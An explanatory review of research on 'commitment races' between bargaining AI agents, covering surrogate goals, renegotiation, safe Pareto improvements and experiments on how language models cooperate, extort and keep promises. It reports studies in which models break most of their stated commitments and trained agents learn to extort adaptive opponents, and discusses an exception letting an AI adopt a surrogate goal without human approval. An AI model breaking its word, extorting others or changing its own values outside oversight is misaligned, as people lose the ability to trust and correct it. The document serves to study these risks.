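A now hands its bargaining over to a successor that also hates to see B burn its own money. B can make the same demand but threaten to burn 1.9 points' worth of its money instead of hurting A. If the successor gives in as often as A gave in to the original threat, B gains 0.42 points on average and A loses only 0.8, because B no longer hurts A when refused.

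The successor has to care almost equally about the two threats. If it gives in to the new threat less than about 79 per cent of the time, B does better by making the original threat. If it gives in much more often than A did, A meets demands more often and attracts more threats. B also has to believe that the successor's new goal is genuine, and may need to examine closely how the successor makes decisions.

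### Two demands for 60 per cent

Renegotiation is another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An agent adds a clause to its usual bargaining program, and the clause has no effect unless the other agent's program has one too. If both programs have the clause, the agents still make their usual demands. If those demands clash, each agent proposes a less harmful outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match.

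In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs are bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take control without doomsday devices. Two sides could also promise to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

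The choice of fallback matters in the earlier case of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose the resource is 100 units and a war would leave each with 10. Either AI would have got 40 by accepting the other's demand.

| If both demand 60 | Each gets | Compared with accepting the other's demand |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 10 | 30 less |
| They take 40 each and leave 20 unused | 40 | the same |
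| They split the resource equally | 50 | 10 more |

An AI gains by demanding 60 if the fallback for clashing demands is an equal split, which looks like the natural choice. If the other AI asks for 40, the first gets 60, and if the other also asks for 60, the first gets 50 instead of the 40 it would get by giving in. A simulated war in which the winner takes everything has the same effect, since two equally strong AIs would average 50 each.

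If they take 40 each, neither does better by clashing than by giving in. They waste 20 units, but a war would waste 80. The AIs have to include this fallback when they lock in their demands, because a successor that can only insist on 60 will fight.

### What each side can count on

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether self-interested agents would choose to renegotiate. In their model, players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs may be wrong.

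In one example of the problem, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting happens and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield. If they clash, renegotiation could let them fall back on the third slot.

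But players may also disagree about which fallback to use, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap.

In Chicken, each driver can offer every outcome that gives the other exactly −1 and themselves −1 or better. The two sets of offers overlap only where both get −1. A driver who gives way also gets −1, so neither rewards the other for clashing. They could reach this outcome by both swerving and each giving up another half a point.

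In general, each player can count on at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In Chicken, this limits the loss from a clash to 1 point instead of 10. In the meeting example, it guarantees each principal 1. If two sides can divide a resource in any way, giving everything to one side is efficient, so neither side is guaranteed any of it, though the guarantee could still spare them the further losses of a war. The two AIs can count on 40 units each only if no possible deal gives either of them less.

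This result assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that their programs can read each other's code exactly, and that a player who is indifferent between renegotiating and not will renegotiate. Each player must also be certain that the other won't bargain harder just because that player is willing to renegotiate or has added outcomes of this kind to its own set.

That last assumption matters because a less harmful crash makes daring more attractive. If each driver loses only 1 point in a crash, A does no worse by daring than by swerving when the other driver dares, and does half a point better when the other driver swerves. Two drivers who would both have swerved, for −0.5 each, may now both dare and get −1 each, so the improvement is safe only if the agents' demands stay the same.

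The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two ways to state this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

An AI might demand 60 units from everyone because it expects most opponents to renegotiate, but demand only 50 if it expected them not to. This AI satisfies the first condition but not the second. If it demands 60 from an AI that demands 50 and does not renegotiate, they go to war over 10 units, which they would have avoided if the first AI had not expected renegotiation.

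The group also wants to fix a flaw in the published method, which offers its fallback even to opponents who have bargained more aggressively to exploit it. The method could instead withhold the fallback from these opponents. But an agent would then have to verify what its opponent would have demanded in other circumstances, which is harder than checking what it did demand.

### Agreements that outsiders can check

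In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises without anyone inspecting an AI's goals.

One method is to play the game on paper. Suppose two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. They agree to write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out the outcome chosen in advance for that combination. The table gives their payoffs.

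| Choices | If played for real | If played on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff on paper is 0.6 times the real one, plus 2. (The paper's table gives −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) This rescaling leaves each country's incentives unchanged, so both should choose as they would have in reality, and neither can end up worse off. The gains are possible because the countries have options they would not normally use, such as claiming the whole seaway.

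The running example, Chicken, has no such unused options. Every outcome except the crash is already efficient, so the paper version could improve only the crash. Improving the crash would make daring safer and give the drivers a reason to play differently.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments. Payments between the drivers do not help in this game either, but an outsider who buys a kind of reverse insurance can. The drivers write down their choices, then both swerve, whatever they wrote. They then make payments that leave each with what it would have got if both had acted on their written choices. If only A wrote "dare", B pays A half a point. If both wrote "dare", each pays 9.5 points to the outsider, which leaves each driver as badly off as a real crash would.

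The outsider pays for this chance in advance. If the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, both write "dare" once in 361 games, so the chance of winning 19 points is worth 1/19 of a point. The drivers split this payment, which raises each driver's average from about −0.53 to −0.5, and no cars crash.

For this to work, the drivers must be able to pay a penalty as painful as a crash. They must also not commit to a choice before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a double dare more likely. Neither driver may use the price to guess what the other will do, so a third party might have to hold the money until both have played.

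If all the players could prove what they would have done without any agreement, they could commit to replacing any wasteful result with a better one, and would not need a paper game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this is possible in every game where a wasteful result could occur. Players can rarely prove this, though one who is known to copy a public figure's choices might be able to.

Players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing side payments made improvements on paper games available much more often. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could then disagree about how to share the gains.

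### How early commitments could rule these methods out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident enough to leave the matter to them. One danger is that AIs or their developers will hastily make commitments that leave no room for a fallback, such as giving a successor strict orders to demand 60 units and never accept less.

Even a sensible safety rule, such as developers forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could have this effect. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

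Another danger is that AIs will lose the incentive to use these methods while they are still able to. The order of events may matter most for surrogate goals. If A adopts the goal first, its successor decides how to bargain while caring about the threats it will actually face. If A commits to its demands first, it may ask for too much, because it expects threats to be aimed at something it does not yet care about. Opponents who foresee this may refuse to go along with the surrogate goal.

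The timing of renegotiation is less clear. The 2024 result assumes that both sides commit simultaneously. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the group has not yet checked this carefully. If the result is weaker when one side moves first, the other side may no longer have a reason to renegotiate with an agent that waits too long. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a shortage of researchers is holding back its work on these methods.

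### Who has to take part, and when

The proposals differ in what they ask of the other side and in how early they must begin.

| Proposal | Does the other side have to take part? | When must it be in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone thinking about exploiters | No | Before the agent learns much about them |
| Act on calculations, not observations | No, but agents that ignore their own calculations can exploit it | Before the other side chooses its move |
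| Boomerang | Yes | Before either side binds itself elsewhere |
| Surrogate goal | It need not adopt one, but must redirect its threats | Arguably before any other bargaining commitment |
| Renegotiation | Yes | By the time the demands become binding |
| Playing on paper | Yes | Before either side makes an irreversible move |

An agent can delay its commitments or choose the order in which it learns things on its own, but neither protects it from an opponent that has already committed. Renegotiation can make a clash with such an opponent less harmful, but only if the opponent's commitment includes a matching clause. Boomerang and paper games need an agreement before anyone acts, when the agents may not yet know whom they will face.

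Surrogate goals may have to come first, but an agent can adopt one early without deciding what to demand. One of Kokotajlo's critics concludes from this that developers should leave most bargaining decisions to more capable AIs and concentrate on putting safeguards like these in place before it is too late.

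## Whether capable AI agents would be driven into these races

Safeguards are urgent only if capable agents would otherwise hurry to commit. Theorists disagree about whether they would, partly because they make different guesses about how AI systems will think, compete and behave.

### How long an agent can wait

Kokotajlo's agents hurry because they might learn of a rival's commitment before making their own. A LessWrong post from April 2025 argued that they don't need to. The post imagines superintelligent AIs that are too far apart to communicate and that bargain by simulating each other. Such an AI learns of the other's commitment only when it examines the other, so it can think about its own demand for as long as it likes if it commits before looking. The only other limit the post identified was that an AI that used an enormous amount of computing power on its decision might become too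 hard for others to simulate, so they would never learn of its commitment.

Two agents that bind themselves without looking may still make incompatible demands, so the post adds a rule for splitting a pie that limits the damage. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51 per cent. Each starts with half of the pie and destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, which leaves both with 49. Each then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51. Both are two points short, so each destroys one more point. That leaves them with 48 per cent and another point short, so each destroys half a point more, and so on. The shares settle at 47 per cent each, so the agents waste 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

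The extra destruction discourages agents from claiming too much. Suppose A claims 70 per cent and B claims 51. If each destroyed only the excess, A would keep 49 per cent, the most it could get given B's claim. A would therefore lose nothing by asking for 70, and would get all 70 if B asked for only 30. Under the full rule, A ends up with 28 per cent and B with 9. If the agents claim too little, backup commitments divide nearly all of the remainder between them.

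Like Yudkowsky's partial refusals, the rule makes an excessive claim unprofitable against an opponent who holds firm. The losses are small only when the claims add up to little more than the whole. Two agents that each claim 60 per cent get 20 per cent each, and if each claims two thirds, both get nothing. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's claims well.

But the agents must still rely on a prior under this rule. By asking for one more point, an agent gains about half a point if the claims are compatible and loses a point if they overlap. It should therefore ask for more whenever it puts the chance of an overlap below about one in three, but if both agents are too optimistic, their claims will overlap.

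### Turning into a rock

The post also considers agents that turn themselves into "rocks" with ultimatums, much like the boulders in the discussion of Samin's post. The author replied that this works only if others know about the rock before they choose their own commitments. If they deliberately avoid looking, the rock's ultimatum has to be compatible with their commitments, so the agent might as well ask for half.

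A commenter added that agents couldn't get around this for long by hiding where a rock came from. If most rocks in negotiations come from agents trying to get an unfair share, others will start to suspect every rock and refuse its demands.

The author soon became less confident, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. This is close to Soto's point that an agent can learn by thinking what it would learn by looking. Three days later, the author conceded a potentially fatal flaw involving an exception that a firm agent would want to make.

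Suppose A has resolved never to give way in Chicken. A could make an exception for any driver who threw out the steering wheel before realising that A would make this exception. Swerving for such a driver leaves A 9 points better off than crashing. The exception also seems not to encourage anyone to commit, because a driver who throws out the wheel to exploit it doesn't qualify. But if many agents reason like A, they will swerve for a driver who commits without thinking about how others will respond, and may not swerve for one who thinks first. Committing hastily is then an advantage again, although an agent that knows this can no longer benefit from it.

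The author now defends the pie rule only as a way to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. They restated it in a comment on the 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* and said they no longer believed the rest of their own post.

The 2026 model has no fixed deadline either. Its bargaining phase starts once each agent knows which program the other has committed to, and the agents' choices determine when that happens. Before then, an agent can make partial commitments, such as delegating to a successor, and put off the rest until it has learned more.

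Even so, an agent may have a reason to shut out information early. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will follow it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. She can show him that it won't by making herself unable to learn of his commitments until her own is ready. This is dangerous because Bob may do the same.

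In this model, the pressure to race comes from the interval between knowing what to commit to and being able to prove the commitment. Some disputes also have deadlines. In legal settlements and the allocation of computing power, two of the model's examples, a decision may be due before the parties finish thinking.

An experiment could measure the pressure by setting no outside deadline, letting agents commit whenever they liked, and hiding the other side's commitments until they chose to look. The 2025 argument would be right about these agents if they thought for as long as they would without a rival and then made compatible demands. It would be wrong if they rushed to commit, or if thinking longer led them to guess the rival's demand and yield to it.

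### Which agents would survive

Agents might also come to commit early because training or competition removes the ones that wait. But Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent that always dares because its prior favours daring is making a very risky bet, and that agents making such bets tend not to survive.

Suppose a bet has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. A gambler who stakes everything each time increases their average wealth by 20 per cent per round, but has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing the stakes that give the fastest long-run growth, the gambler would stake a fifth of their wealth each round. Their wealth would then typically grow by about 2 per cent per round, and they would never go broke.

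Soto compares updateful agents to Kelly bettors. If one driver in 50 will not swerve, a driver who never swerves does better on average than one who always swerves. But if crashes are fatal, the driver who never swerves has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a hundred encounters.

Soto also points out that updateful agents may lose most of their resources because others exploit them. Soto is unsure which effect would be stronger in the training of a single AI, in dealings between AIs on Earth, or in encounters between galaxies.

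With the payoffs of the running example, the two effects balance. Suppose some agents always dare, the others look and give way, and the type with the higher average payoff spreads. Agents that always dare then do better than the others when they make up less than one in 19 of the population, and worse when they make up more. Their share would therefore settle at one in 19, and one encounter in 361 would end in a crash. If a crash meant losing 100 points instead of 10, their share would settle at one in 199. A handful of powerful AIs that met only once would have no time to reach such a balance.

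*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that flexible agents get exploited. The researchers trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with half of the games against other learning agents and half against opponents with simple strategies drawn at random. The networks were not told which kind they faced, so they learned to work it out from the opponent's moves and adapt.

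The researchers then froze an agent that adapted in this way and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting, as did agents that were told who their opponent was.

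This supports Soto's concern about flexible agents, and shows that two agents trying to exploit each other can avoid disaster. But these extorters had 100 rounds in which to respond to each other, whereas two drivers who have thrown out their steering wheels can't respond at all.

Training may also change how a model thinks about decisions in general. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reinforcement learning on games against a copy of itself made the language model Kimi more favourable to causal decision theory. An agent that follows this theory considers only what its choice will cause, so it defects against its copy and keeps its $100 in the coin puzzle. The training therefore pushed Kimi away from updatelessness, though this was only one model and one kind of game. Agents that follow causal decision theory also still have a motive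 to race, because throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken causes the other driver to swerve.

A LessWrong commenter suggested that if causal decision theorists gain by committing to act like agents with a rival theory, selection should favour the rival theory. Another participant replied that causal decision theorists gain only where the commitment causes others to predict their behaviour differently, so they could act like updateless agents only in those cases.

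Soto thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might depend on accidents of its training and history. Soto doesn't think it more than 80 per cent likely that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness, that this degree will be high, or that they will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. Soto's own estimate is below 50 per cent. Soto adds that if superintelligences did adopt strong updateless commitments, it would probably be bad news, because such commitments complicate bargaining.

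These figures are personal judgements, and a failure to converge would not make races inevitable. With the payoffs in the running example, a driver who would otherwise dare has reason to swerve if there is even a 5 per cent chance that the other driver will make the same choice.

Researchers could test for selection by repeating Weis and colleagues' experiment with a one-shot game of Chicken in which a crash removes both players from the population. They could vary how well the players read each other and see whether agents that fix their demands in advance become more common. Starting from many different populations would show whether agents converge on one policy, the subject of Soto's estimates.

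### Leaving the problem to later AIs

A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that some of the work can be left to them, but less than critics suggest. Commitment races are subtle, and they may be unlike anything an AI has thought about before. An AI can be very good at pursuing a goal alone, or at solving problems where everyone gains by cooperating, without being good at bargaining over who gets what. DiGiovanni thinks it would be complacent to assume that early AIs that get into commitment races will understand them better than human specialists do.

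People could also build bad decisions into those AIs. DiGiovanni's example is training an AI to follow a fair bargaining policy with no protection if others don't accept it. A wiser successor might then already be bound by that policy. Work on methods for making cooperative commitments credible may also need to start early, since work on making AIs do what their developers want won't necessarily produce them.

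Even an AI that shares its developers' goals could take risks they would reject, because it might have a different view of decision theory. DiGiovanni proposes, at minimum, instructing AIs to be cautious about such problems when they think they must decide without consulting people. The people they do consult would also need to understand the problems. Soto suggests that if developers saw a new AI about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it things they are confident it can safely know, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.

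These are reasons to prepare for races, but they don't show that races are likely. The case for waiting would be stronger if models became better at reasoning about commitments as they improved at other things.

### What current models do

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni plans to look for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Another test would check whether models facing a high-stakes decision commit before gathering relevant information, even when they have the time and tools to gather it. Committing that early would closely resemble the haste Kokotajlo fears. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents.

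The agenda's only finding so far is anecdotal evidence that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background. In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that rule out such improvements. Its guide to the work, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning*, covers methods and next steps but gives no results. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much current models reveal about future ones.

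Other researchers have studied how models choose when they can't communicate. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) argues that interactions between agents with no communication or other causal contact can matter a great deal. A LessWrong comment on a post about "collusion at a distance" between models, mainly GPT-5, says the post shows "superrational" tendencies, meaning that a model expects others who reason like it to make the same choice. The commenter warned that such a model may cooperate with one that doesn't reason like it and be exploited, and cited some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

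*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* reports experiments in which models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. So models don't seem to need to face a copy of themselves to use the reasoning that would lead two similar drivers to swerve. But model families differed substantially, and the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on some of them.

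The researchers could also forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios after seeing it in five to ten others, and their forecasts explained about half of the variation. That may not be accurate enough for Chicken, where always daring beats always giving way only if the other driver foresees it and swerves more than 90 per cent of the time.

Models cooperate less when they have no indication that the other side will choose as they do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds the pattern in its title across models from different providers and generations. AIs from different developers may therefore bargain less similarly than their shared competence suggests.

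They may also fail to notice the difference. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), models had to coordinate without first agreeing on a convention. Some changed their behaviour when the experimenters renamed two signals or translated the instructions into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. The models tended to describe the convention they had chosen as the only natural one. They coordinated worse when told that the same model was playing both roles. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because of a similar mistake.

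Some of the proposed policies require acting at random with set odds, which models also have trouble doing. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) gave models a task with prescribed probabilities, and none kept to them reliably without a randomisation tool. If two drivers each meant to dare one time in 19 but dared one time in ten, they would crash once in 100 encounters instead of once in 361. If a responder accepted demands for $6 out of $10 nine times in ten, instead of just under five times in six, a greedy proposer would average $5.40 rather than just under $5. A tool that supplies random numbers should largely fix this.

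### Promises that do not bind

A model that announces a demand can still abandon it, so the announcement alone is not the kind of commitment that matters in a race. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of various games. One game, El Farol, resembles Chicken with many players, because each player wants to visit a bar only if enough others stay away. GPT agents broke 49 per cent of their commitments in that game, Claude agents 37 per cent and Llama agents 99 per cent. The rates depended heavily on the game and the round. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, GPT agents broke 97 per cent of their commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last.

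*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise found that leading models readily break public promises when doing so benefits them. The experimenters assigned these promises, and argued that models would probably also break promises they chose to make. But a model might take promises it chose more seriously.

Either way, an opponent who knew of these results would have little reason to swerve just because a model said it would dare. For now, models could bind themselves only with outside devices, such as contracts or code they can't change. If they had such devices, their tendency to break promises would no longer protect them from a race.

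*GT-HarmBench* (2026) could help show how models respond to a rival's commitment. It includes prompts in which the other party has only stated its intention and others in which it has signed a binding contract with penalties for breaking it. Comparing a model's choices in Chicken under the two kinds of prompt would show whether it gives way only to credible commitments, as a coward in Kokotajlo's sense would.

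*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests models on Chicken and other games played without communication, and uses the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark for coordination. With the payoffs in the running example, the crash rate would be more informative than the average score, because two drivers who always swerve get −0.5 each, which is nearly the same as the −0.53 from the mixed equilibrium.

None of these studies lets a model choose when to commit or whether to learn the other side's demand. A limited search found no 2026 study of bargaining between language models that gives models these choices.

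The Copenhagen experiment would be easy to adapt for AI models. A model in the role of B could choose whether to see A's demand, and A would learn of that choice in only some games. If the model could exploit the value of ignorance, it would refuse to look only when A could see the refusal. Letting the model bind itself to a demand at any time, with no penalty for waiting, would show whether it also rushes to commit. The first round would be the most informative, because the human players needed practice and AIs in a real commitment race may not get any.
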